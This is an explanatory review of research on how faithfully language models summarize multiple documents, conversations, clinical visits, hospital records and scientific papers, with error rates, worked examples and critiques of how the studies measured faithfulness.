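| Error | Sentence in the summary | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Joining facts about different people | Weber, who inspected the bridge, said it was safe for cars. | Anna Weber inspected it, and Paul Weber called it safe. |
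| Crediting the wrong source | The council reported cracks in two supports. | The cracks were in the newspaper's report. |
| Presenting one view as shared | The documents agree that closing the bridge would ruin local shops. | Only the traders' chairman made this claim. |
| Smoothing over disagreement | The bridge has cracks but is safe for cars. | The engineer who found the cracks considers it unsafe. |

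Automatic checks can easily miss a sentence that hides a disagreement between documents. The sentence here makes two claims, that the bridge has cracks and that it is safe for cars, and each is supported by a document. Many checks pass a claim if any document supports it. The method that Wan and colleagues recommended for long inputs has the same weakness because it keeps a sentence's highest score across the documents.

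Models also mix up people with the same name. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, gave models documents about several people called Michael Jordan and asked where Michael Jordan was educated. The models of the time often merged facts about different people or didn't make clear which one they meant. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) collected 500 shared names from Wikipedia and showed that a model can write a biography full of true claims that is false as a whole, because the claims are about different people.

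Search assistants can make it look as if several sources share a view by citing copies of a single source. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's assistant Yuanbao that had passed an automatic correctness check. In 33% of them, several cited pages traced back to the same original source. Each citation may support the claim, but a reader who sees three links will probably assume that three sources confirmed it independently.

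### A test with known contents

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, measured how well models summarize sets of 2 to 10 documents. They used SummHay, a collection of 500 artificial news articles and 500 artificial conversations, averaging about 750 words each. Its creators generated the documents from lists of facts, called insights, so researchers know what each document contains. Each insight appears in at least six documents, and none contradicts another.

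Belem and colleagues drew 500 random sets of documents of each size and asked five models to list, in bullet points, what the documents contained about a given subtopic. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B. GPT-4o mini then compared each bullet with the known insights on that subtopic. A bullet that matched none of them, even partly, counted as a hallucination.

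The average rate was 20% to 45% for news and 52% to 75% for conversations, depending on the model and the number of documents. Going from 2 documents to 10 changed the rate by no more than five percentage points for most models and by up to ten for Gemini. However, the summaries missed more of the insights as the number of documents grew.

However, when the researchers checked more than 700 bullets from two-document summaries by hand, they found that the usual faults were straying from the subtopic, repeating a point or being too generic, and that most of these "hallucinations" were not invented. On the news articles, misrepresented details and fabrications together made up roughly 19% to 40% of each model's errors. Applying those shares to the overall news rates suggests that somewhere between 4% and 18% of bullets were unfaithful to the documents.

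In a second task, the models had to report only insights that the documents shared. The average rate rose by about ten points for news and four for conversations. In the hand check of this task, 59% to 67% of the errors were bullets that presented one document's content as shared, like the claim that all three documents agreed about the shops.

Later bullets were more likely to be wrong than earlier ones, though accuracy was also lower at the very start, where models often opened with a broad statement. GPT-4o and Gemini tended to end with one or two "takeaway" bullets, which counted as errors even if they were true. The drop in accuracy near the end is therefore weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than the similar drop in long summaries.

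Belem and colleagues also asked models to summarize a related subtopic that the documents didn't cover. The prompt told the models to answer "No insights found" in such cases, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary up to 79% of the time and GPT-4o up to 44%. Llama 3.1 did best, declining 71% of the time on news. Models generally became less likely to decline as the number of documents grew.

The closest later test, *GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), concerns question answering. It gave models retrieved passages, and even the best model declined only 31% of the questions for which no passage was relevant. The problem clearly persisted in 2025, but neither test includes models from 2026.

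### When the sources disagree

SummHay contains no contradictions, but real collections often do, and the right way to handle a disagreement depends on its cause. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, distinguish five situations:

| Relation between the sources | Example question | Appropriate answer |
|---|---|---|
| They give the same answer | When did the Titanic set sail? | Give the answer directly |
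| They give different but compatible answers | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine them without framing them as a debate |
| They hold conflicting opinions or report conflicting research | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describe the debate neutrally |
| Some are out of date | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Use the latest figure |
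| Some are wrong | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the wrong ones |

They tested models on 458 questions with about nine search results each. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode handled conflicting opinions appropriately in only 36% of cases, compared with 74% to 83% for the other situations. When it failed, it usually gave only one side or strongly favored one. Yet across all the questions, the search results supported 96% of its factual sentences. A model can therefore be faithful in nearly every sentence and still obscure a disagreement among its sources.

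When the model had to name the type of conflict before answering, its success rate with conflicting opinions rose to 73%, while its success rate on questions without a conflict fell slightly, from 78% to 75%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the answers, which is a weakness, although its grades matched human ones in 89% of 100 test cases. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) similarly makes combining conflicting claims an explicit part of the task.

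Numbers need particular care when sources disagree. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a paper on conflicting historical accounts, gives a hypothetical example in which one source puts casualties at 15,000 and another puts them at 1,500. The average, 8,250, appears in neither source, so a summary that gives it is unfaithful to both. A faithful summary reports both figures and attributes each to its source. The paper also warns against "false balance", which means treating a demonstrably false account as a serious alternative.

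*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect disagreement between documents that an answer hides. Software splits the answer into claims and compares each claim with every document separately. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it, and the score is the share of claims in conflict. "The bridge is safe for cars" would be in conflict, because the councillor's statement supports it and the engineer's contradicts it.

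They applied this to answers by GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B to 100 questions on which web pages disagree. Between 51% and 54% of the claims were in conflict, and telling the models to be balanced changed this by less than two percentage points in either direction. That may understate the instructions' effect. An answer can describe both sides in separate sentences, but if the software drops phrases such as "critics argue" when it splits the answer into claims, each side's claims will conflict with the other side's documents.

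Summaries can also omit a disagreement because few people hold one of the views. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two public questions and asked participants whether they thought theirs was a minority view. Every model's summaries represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. A short summary has to leave something out, but one that omits the minority view and presents the rest as what "participants" think implies an agreement that did not exist.

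### Matching the conclusions of medical reviews

In a systematic review, experts gather the studies on a question, judge their quality and decide what they show together. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reach the same conclusions as the experts when given the same studies. Their test, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organization that specializes in systematic reviews. Each question compares an outcome under two treatments. The model can answer that the outcome is higher, lower or the same under the first treatment, or it can answer "insufficient data" or "uncertain effect".

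The models received the full text of each study if its license allowed, and the abstract otherwise. Annotators kept a question only if studies with usable numbers carried at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis. The 25 models included general, reasoning and medical models, and ranged from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek V3 was the most accurate at 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%, each with a margin of about six points. The best clinician, working under a time limit, scored below 75%, so the questions are hard for people too.

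Accuracy generally fell as the studies got longer, though not for models with more than 100 billion parameters, according to an appendix to the preprint (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025). Reasoning did not consistently help, and extra medical training usually made models worse. Accuracy rose with the reviewers' confidence in the evidence and with the share of studies that individually supported the review's conclusion. DeepSeek V3 was 92% accurate when all the studies supported the conclusion and 41% accurate when none did, but this comparison is partly circular because the same model was used to judge what each study showed.

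All the models did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", an answer they rarely gave. One question was whether early HIV treatment, compared with delayed treatment, changes the risk of a harmful immune reaction. One study found no significant difference and another found a higher risk with early treatment, so one model answered "higher". The reviewers considered the effect uncertain because there were very few cases and the people diagnosing them knew which treatment each patient had received. A prompt that told models to grade the quality of the evidence did not solve the problem, and it lowered DeepSeek V3's overall performance by nearly 20%.

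A mismatch can be hard to classify, as a case about cardiac arrest shows. Three trials compared bystanders who gave continuous chest compressions with bystanders who paused for rescue breaths. None found a significant difference in survival to hospital discharge, and the model answered "no difference". But when the reviewers pooled the trials, they found that survival was 21% higher with continuous compressions (risk ratio 1.21, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46).

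Pooling can turn inconclusive results into a significant one because it reduces sampling error. Suppose, for illustration, that the three trials were equally precise and each found a ratio of 1.21. The standard error of the pooled result (on the logarithmic scale used for such ratios) is then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{single}}}{\sqrt{3}}.$$

Calculating back from the pooled interval shows that each trial alone would have had an interval from 0.88 to 1.66. That range includes 1, the value for no difference, while the pooled interval just excludes it.

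The model described the individual trials correctly, but "no significant difference" in each does not imply "no difference" overall, so its conclusion is, strictly speaking, unsupported. MedEvidence itself, however, uses the label "no difference" when reviewers write "no significant difference". The model's main failure was not combining the numbers. An expert who pooled them might still have judged an interval starting at 1.01 unconvincing, but the model's published rationale contains no such argument. A program can combine the numbers, and *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that automates meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of studies.

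Other mismatches have different causes. When asked whether a heart device prevents strokes better than medication, DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" because one of three trials had found a benefit in its secondary analyses. The reviewers concluded that there was no difference. This was mostly a difference in judgment, although reviews normally rely on the main analysis, which found no significant benefit. When asked to compare a cholera vaccine with placebo, the same model compared two doses with three. MedEvidence marks all these answers wrong, so an accuracy of 62% does not mean that 38% of answers were unfaithful.

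In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) had models write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses from the studies' abstracts. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 3.17 out of 5. When the researchers reversed the claims in every abstract, all the models scored about 1, because they based their conclusions on the false versions. Those conclusions could still be faithful summaries of the documents supplied, but Ha and colleagues consider the result a serious weakness, and for medical advice it is.

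### Are several documents harder than one?

Belem and colleagues did not test single-document summaries, and their rates can't be compared with those of Vectara or FACTS Grounding, which use other models, judges and definitions. MedEvidence allows a better comparison because some of its questions are based on one study and others on several. Polzak and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of studies and accuracy. No model reached 60% accuracy even on the single-study questions, so judging a single study accounts for much of the difficulty.

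In *CiteVQA* (2026), a test in which models answer questions and point to the evidence, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 68.9% of the relevant evidence when there was one document and 55.3% when the evidence was spread over several. The questions differed between the two settings, which may explain part of the gap. Answer accuracy stayed fairly stable across settings, but most citation failures involved the wrong page or the wrong part of a page, which makes even a correct answer harder to check.

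## Why are conversations and clinical records hard to summarize faithfully?

A summary of a conversation, like a summary of several documents, has to keep track of who said what. But people who write articles spell things out for strangers, while people talking to each other leave out what the listener already knows. They say "it" and "her", correct themselves in mid-sentence, and settle a question with one word. Take an invented planning meeting:

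1. Ruth asked, "Could we move the open day to the 14th?"
2. Omar said, "I can't do the 14th. I'm picking Leo up from camp."
3. Ruth said, "The 15th, then. No, sorry, the 16th."
4. Omar said, "That could work, if the caterer is free."
5. Ruth asked, "Will you check with her?"
6. Omar said, "Yes."

"Ruth will check with the caterer" names the wrong speaker. To name the right one, a model has to combine three lines, because line 4 shows who "her" is, line 5 contains the task, and line 6 contains only Omar's consent. "The open day will move to the 16th" reports a proposal as a decision, since the date still depends on the caterer. A summary that gives the 15th uses a date that Ruth withdrew. "Omar is picking up his son on the 14th" states a plausible inference as fact, since Leo could be a nephew or a neighbor's child.

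A summary can be faithful to a transcript and still misreport the conversation, because software often produces the transcript too and makes its own mistakes. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a cardiology clinic describes software that turned the drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and the drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. Audio recordings also miss nonverbal answers, such as a nod instead of a spoken "yes".

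### Filling in what speakers leave unsaid

For *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024), two linguists marked unsupported passages in summaries of short everyday dialogues and found at least one in about 23% of GPT-4's summaries. The paper contrasts this with error rates below 5% for GPT-3's news summaries, but crowd workers judged those, so part of the gap may come from the linguists' closer reading.

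A third linguist then sorted the errors. About 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a small open model, were what the paper calls "circumstantial inference", additions that the conversation suggests but does not state. In one dialogue, Greg calls Betsy "honey" and asks her to pick up Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4 describes Johnny as "their son". In another, Cameron calls Peyton "honey" and has no time to bring home a video game, and the summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. Both guesses are reasonable, but neither dialogue confirms them.

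The paper traces these errors to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. So Greg has no reason to tell Betsy whose son Johnny is. A wrong guess would rarely matter in casual conversation. The paper gives a more serious example, in which a model infers that a patient has diabetes from a conversation where the patient and doctor discuss blood sugar.

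Such inferences made up only 1% of the errors by BART, an older system. More than half of the older systems' errors were logical, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced "not", compared with 17% for the two newer language models. The newer models followed the dialogue better, so a larger share of their errors sounded plausible. When they got a reference wrong, they had credited information to the wrong person 58% of the time, while BART had nearly always mixed up a pronoun or noun.

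### Meetings and interviews

TofuEval used 100 longer conversations, half from broadcast interviews and half from city council meetings, each 800 to 1,200 words long. Tang and colleagues had five models summarize each conversation three times, on a different topic each time. Professional linguistic annotators checked all 3,966 summary sentences. They also classed about three quarters of the topics as main and the rest as marginal, meaning the speakers only touched on them. The table gives the percentage of sentences with an error.

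| Model | Interviews, main topics | Interviews, marginal topics | Meetings, main topics | Meetings, marginal topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.8 | 13.6 | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| WizardLM-30B | 14.6 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 26.2 |
| WizardLM-13B | 17.4 | 27.2 | 15.8 | 25.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 19.6 | 35.8 | 17.6 | 36.8 |
| WizardLM-7B | 29.1 | 36.4 | 21.3 | 42.4 |

Every model did worse on marginal topics, which the conversation barely mentioned. Most models filled these summaries with outside knowledge. GPT-3.5 Turbo did this much less. It tended to summarize other parts of the conversation instead, and occasionally wrote that nobody had discussed the topic. Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily more faithful, but their figures support this only weakly, since the two larger WizardLM models made fewer errors than the smallest in every column of the table.

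The models of the time were also poor at judging whether these summaries were faithful. GPT-4's balanced accuracy on single sentences was 80% for interviews and 90% for meetings when the summary covered a marginal topic, but only 65% and 68% when it covered a central one. Tang and colleagues suggest that additions from outside the conversation, which are common in summaries of marginal topics, are easier to spot than subtle distortions of what a speaker said. The open models scored between 48% and 62%, mostly little better than guessing.

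All these models are now obsolete, so their error rates are out of date. *DIAL-SUMMER*, from February 2026, tested newer models as judges of dialogue summaries in general. GPT-5 was good at detecting missing turns and opinions presented as facts, and moderately good at detecting wrong speakers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well at detecting wrong speakers and information added from outside the dialogue. But every judge had trouble with sentences that changed the meaning of what someone had said, the kind of subtle distortion that GPT-4 missed in 2024.

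### Notes from medical visits

Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft a note for the doctor to check and sign. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, reports hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure is a percentage of sentences and comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), a study by a scribe vendor. It tested 18 ways of producing notes, nearly all with GPT-4, each on 25 recorded consultations between real clinicians and actors.

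Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, and 84 of those were major. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, the doctors judged 1,712 (3.45%) to be relevant but missing from the notes, and 286 of those omissions were major. Hallucinations were rarer than omissions but more often major (44% against 17%). Nearly a third of the hallucinations stated the opposite of what the speakers had said.

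The notes averaged 29 sentences, so an average rate of 1.47% works out to one hallucinated sentence for every 2.4 notes, and one major hallucination for about every five. Results varied widely between prompts, as the next table shows. Each figure is a total for 25 notes.

| Change to the process | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised template and more detailed style rules | 4 → 1 | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
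| Extracting a list of facts before writing the note | 4 → 25 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |

The revised prompt told GPT-4 to include every important negative finding, to always record whether the patient had allergies, and to list only signs, not symptoms, under the physical examination. Because several instructions changed at once, the results do not show which one helped. The drop from four major hallucinations to one could also be due to chance. Asgari and colleagues compared prompts on the same consultations they used to improve them, which tends to make the best prompt look better than it is. The harm from extracting facts first is too large to dismiss on these grounds. The extra step carries the same risk as merging summaries of a long book.

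Even with the better prompt, a doctor who sees 25 patients a day would have to find about one major hallucination a day among hundreds of correct sentences. Doctors also make mistakes in their own notes. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions, though different people labelled those notes.

### Is an inferred diagnosis an error?

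When doctors write clinical notes, they translate what patients say into medical terms, such as "postprandial pain" for "pain after every meal", and draw conclusions from symptoms. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, argue that strict faithfulness checks wrongly penalize models for doing the same. In their example, a patient has burning pain after meals and has taken ibuprofen daily for six months. The note lists peptic ulcer disease as a working diagnosis, although the doctor never named it.

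Researchers at Augnito, another vendor, tested two versions of an LLM judge on notes from 100 consultations. When the judge had to flag everything that nobody had explicitly said, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. A second version, which accepted reasonable medical inferences and could look up terms in medical databases, found a rate of 9.1%. Human annotators found 10.4%. Although these last two averages are similar, the second judge and the annotators may have flagged different claims.

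The first judge was clearly too strict, since a translation into medical language is a paraphrase. An inferred diagnosis is different because the assessment in a note is supposed to be the doctor's own. The doctor in the example may have suspected something else, or not made up their mind. One medical officer quoted in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation of a scribe in outpatient clinics, complained that the scribe "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". Australia's regulator makes the same distinction and, according to Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) in *One note in three*, regulates a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis that the clinician did not state, but not if it only transcribes.

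### Commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes in the summer of 2026 and examined the 565 notes that came out. Many of the errors they found match those in the invented meeting, with higher stakes:

| In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|
| The clinician offers a choice of two antibiotics | Two prescriptions |
| The patient still has to book a heart tracing (ECG) | An ECG performed in the clinic that day |
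| The clinician proposes a thumb splint, then changes it to a wrist brace | Thumb splint applied |
| The clinician asks if an earlier doctor explained the risks of aspirin | The clinician explained them in this consultation |
| A patient with chest pain gives an inaudible answer about allergies | An aspirin allergy |
| On the telephone, the clinician says they cannot examine the patient | A physical examination that describes the rash |

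The aspirin allergy could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two of the three products invented examinations, for a total of ten telephone consultations. In these cases, the scribes wrote up patients' descriptions as clinicians' observations.

To count errors, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 search every note 12 times for possible mistakes. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then reviewed the 5,898 most important candidates and were told to reject any they could defensibly reject. GPT-5.4 settled disagreements. By this standard, 31% of notes had at least one error. The scribes had no access to patient records, so some of these errors, such as invented names and dates, might not occur in a clinic whose software fills in those details. Excluding such errors, 25% of notes had at least one.

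The measured error rate depends heavily on the reviewer's instructions. On a sample of 115 notes, the strict review found errors in 28%. When Claude Opus 5 was instead told to keep any candidate error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it found errors in 97%. Two clinicians checked 33 confirmed errors and 13 rejected candidates without knowing which were which. They judged 32 of the confirmed errors and all 13 rejected candidates to be real errors. Either the strict review discards many real errors, or clinicians tend to accept whatever someone flags.

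Automatic review is much better at finding additions than omissions. In a companion paper that Fox and colleagues summarize, LLM judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling clean notes from notes with added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 when the notes had missing content. Guessing would score 0.5.

Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes for comparison, but a study led by the US Veterans Health Administration did. It gave 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians the same recordings of five simulated visits. UW Medicine reports that the human notes scored higher in every case. According to NEJM Clinician, some recordings had background noise, accented speech or speakers in masks. The largest gap was for a noisy recording, for which Epocrates reports average scores of 43.8 out of 50 for clinicians and 20.3 for AI scribes. The scores also measure organization and usefulness, so they are only indirect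 evidence about faithfulness. Clinicians may also take more care when writing for a study than they would at the end of a long day.

Studies of scribes in everyday use mostly rely on what doctors notice:

- In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomized trial with 238 doctors, users of two scribes reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". The trial recorded one adverse event, a mild one.
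- In the outpatient evaluation, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations, including medications, allergies and blood pressure readings that nobody had discussed.
- For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians rated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. Fox and colleagues report that 18% had an accidental omission, close to the 15% in their own audit.

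Doctors can't report errors they overlook, so these figures are probably too low. Clinician review, the main safeguard, has the same weakness. British regulators do not treat a scribe that summarizes visits as a medical device, on the grounds that a clinician reviews each note. In August 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 27 scribes were in use and that the patient body Healthwatch England had found errors in drug names and diagnoses.

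### Hospital records

A discharge summary condenses the record of a patient's hospital stay. A model writing one works from written notes, which avoid the problem of speakers' pronouns in conversations but are repetitive. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 54% to 78% of the text in hospital notes duplicated earlier notes. A suspected diagnosis that doctors later ruled out may therefore appear many times and the correction only once.

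In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Kornblith and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarize 100 emergency visits to a San Francisco hospital. Only 33% of the summaries were free of errors, while 42% contained hallucinations and 47% left out relevant information. Most errors were minor. The average potential for harm was 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and only three errors by GPT-4 or the older GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 4, the level for possible permanent harm. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, raters gave model-written notes for the next team 4.52 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.90 for physicians' notes. Both studies used models that are now old.

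Newer automatic checks look promising. Fox and colleagues cite one that had access to the patient's record and agreed with clinicians on 93% of the statements in summaries of hospital stays. But such a check only compares the summary with the record, and scribes now write part of the record. Suppose a scribe turns a telephone call about a cough into a note that the patient's lungs sounded clear, although nobody listened to them. The next doctor may rely on the note and decide against an X-ray. If the patient later goes to the hospital, a discharge summary that repeats the finding will be faithful to the record and will pass the check. Only a recording of the call, if the clinic kept one, would reveal the error.

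## How do summaries of scientific papers overgeneralize the findings?

A summary of a scientific paper overgeneralizes when it applies a finding to more people, times or cases than the paper did. This can mislead readers even if the summary invents nothing. For example, "the treatment was effective in this trial" does not entail "the treatment is effective", because other patients may be older, sicker or on different drugs. The main evidence on how often models make this change comes from *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts.

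### What counted as a generalized conclusion

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary ones such as *Nature* and *Science*. They added 100 full articles on clinical studies. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of the abstracts and 600 of the articles. Two experts then checked every text for three kinds of result claim:

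- A generic claim is a present-tense statement about a whole category, with no quantifier such as "many" or "75%".
- A present-tense claim describes a result as holding now, not just in the sample studied.
- An action-guiding claim recommends something.

A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing where they came from and mostly agreed with the experts. The table gives one shortened example of each shift.

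| Shift | In the abstract | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Specific group to generic | Among patients who had a hip or knee replaced, aspirin resulted in more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin did | The study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots after these operations (LLaMA 3.3) |
| Past to present | Drinking caffeinated coffee did not result in significantly more early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine | Drinking caffeinated coffee does not significantly increase early heartbeats (ChatGPT-3.5) |
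| Description to recommendation | The results support the use of the Mediterranean diet in patients who already have heart disease | The Mediterranean diet "should be considered" for such patients (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

A text counted as "generalized" if it contained at least one of these claims. In practice, tense seems to have determined whether it did. For the four older models, Peters and Chin-Yee list how many summaries were generalized when the abstract was restricted, and how many changed past tense to present. The two counts are equal for each combination of model and prompt. For example, both are 41 for GPT-4 Turbo with the simplest prompt.

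Under that prompt, each of the four models dropped a recommendation more often than it added one, so recommendations did not contribute to the increase. In 200 summaries, LLaMA 2 dropped ten recommendations and added five.

### Results by model

According to the paper's abstract, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized "in 26–73% of cases". These figures are percentage-point differences between the summaries and the 100 medical abstracts they were based on. Of the original abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion. With a simple request for a summary, 46 of DeepSeek's summaries had one, a difference of 26 points. With a prompt that asked for accuracy, 93 of LLaMA 3.3's did, a difference of 73 points. The range covers three models and several prompts, but only medical abstracts.

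Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, claims that chatbots produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That is broader than the study's finding, because the 73% comes from one model with one prompt, and the study measured whether the summaries' conclusions were broader than those in the papers, not whether they were false.

The next table shows how many of the 100 medical summaries had a generalized conclusion. The step-by-step prompt included the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step". A dash means that Peters and Chin-Yee list no result for that combination.

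| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, for comparison | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
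| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Only 80 of the abstracts had a restricted conclusion that a model could overgeneralize. With the accuracy prompt, LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized 73 of them.

Of the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary journals, 88 already had a generalized conclusion (calculated by subtracting the medical abstracts from the totals for all 200). With the simple prompt, between 83 and 91 of each of the four older models' summaries of those abstracts had one. The older models therefore widened conclusions almost only in medicine. Peters and Chin-Yee list no results for the newer models on the multidisciplinary abstracts.

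In a regression that accounted for prompt and temperature, summaries from six of the ten models generalized significantly more than the abstracts. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 Turbo and all three Claude models. This does not show that the newer Claude models kept the original scope. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries were broader than the abstract for 22 medical abstracts and narrower for two, a split very unlikely to be due to chance. Its regression result (p = 0.064) was also close to that of ChatGPT-4.5 (p = 0.047), which Peters and Chin-Yee count as significant, although their corrected threshold was 0.025. Only Claude 2 showed no increase.

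Newer models generally did worse than older ones from the same company, though ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o. Even within the Claude family, the count rose from 19 to 31 to 40. But Peters and Chin-Yee used most of the newer models through chat websites, where the companies' undisclosed settings may also have affected the summaries.

One such setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks the next token. If the model gives token $i$ a score $z_i$, the software picks it at temperature $T$ with probability

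$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

As the temperature approaches 0, the most likely token gets nearly all the probability. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 400 summaries at temperature 0, and the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a model that generalized in half of its summaries at 0.7 would do so in about 19% at 0.

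### Comparison with expert summaries

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest that experts write for clinicians. These expert summaries did not generalize significantly more than the articles, but summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by these models as in the expert summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

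The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but the figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 20% of the expert summaries had generalized conclusions, their odds would be 0.25 and the models' odds would be about 1.21. About 55% of the models' summaries would then have generalized conclusions, which is less than three times the experts' share. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* repeats the "five times", applies it to Llama as well, and bases it on all 4,900 summaries. The comparison covered only 600 summaries, none of them by Llama or Claude.

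The pooled ratio also combines very different results. Four of the six sets of summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, with ratios from 2.1 to 6.5. The ratio was 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

### Does asking for accuracy backfire?

The accuracy prompt told models "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". Across the models, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 1.9 times as high with this prompt as with the simple prompt (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The press release warns against expecting such a request to make a summary more reliable.

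The effect varied greatly between models. DeepSeek's excess over the abstracts' baseline of 20% rose from 26 to 67 percentage points, ChatGPT-4o's from 45 to 60, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 14 to 26. GPT-4 Turbo's and LLaMA 3.3's rose by only six and four points, which could be chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4, which is also a small change.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the prompt warning about errors may backfire in the way that telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They say this is untested, and the results for the step-by-step prompt cast some doubt on it. That prompt used a phrase about working carefully instead of a warning about errors, yet it raised DeepSeek's excess from 26 to 48 points and ChatGPT-4o's from 45 to 55. Much of the increase may therefore come from something else the two prompts share.

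One possibility is that both prompts produced longer summaries, which have more room for a generalized claim. The regression did not adjust for length.

The prompt's request for accuracy was also vague. It did not tell the model to keep the tense, population or limits of the original claim, so a model could follow it and still treat "is effective" as accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers make their systems report results in the past tense, but they did not test this. Their results show that a general request for accuracy is an unreliable safeguard, but not that it usually makes summaries worse.

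### Are these changes errors?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch accepts that models often loosen the wording of abstracts but questions whether this is always a fault. The coffee example supports him, since few readers would take a different meaning from "does not increase" than from "did not result in more".

Leading medical journals commonly report findings in the past tense, while most of the abstracts from the multidisciplinary journals already contained generalized claims. The study may therefore have partly measured models rewriting medical abstracts in a style that other journals accept.

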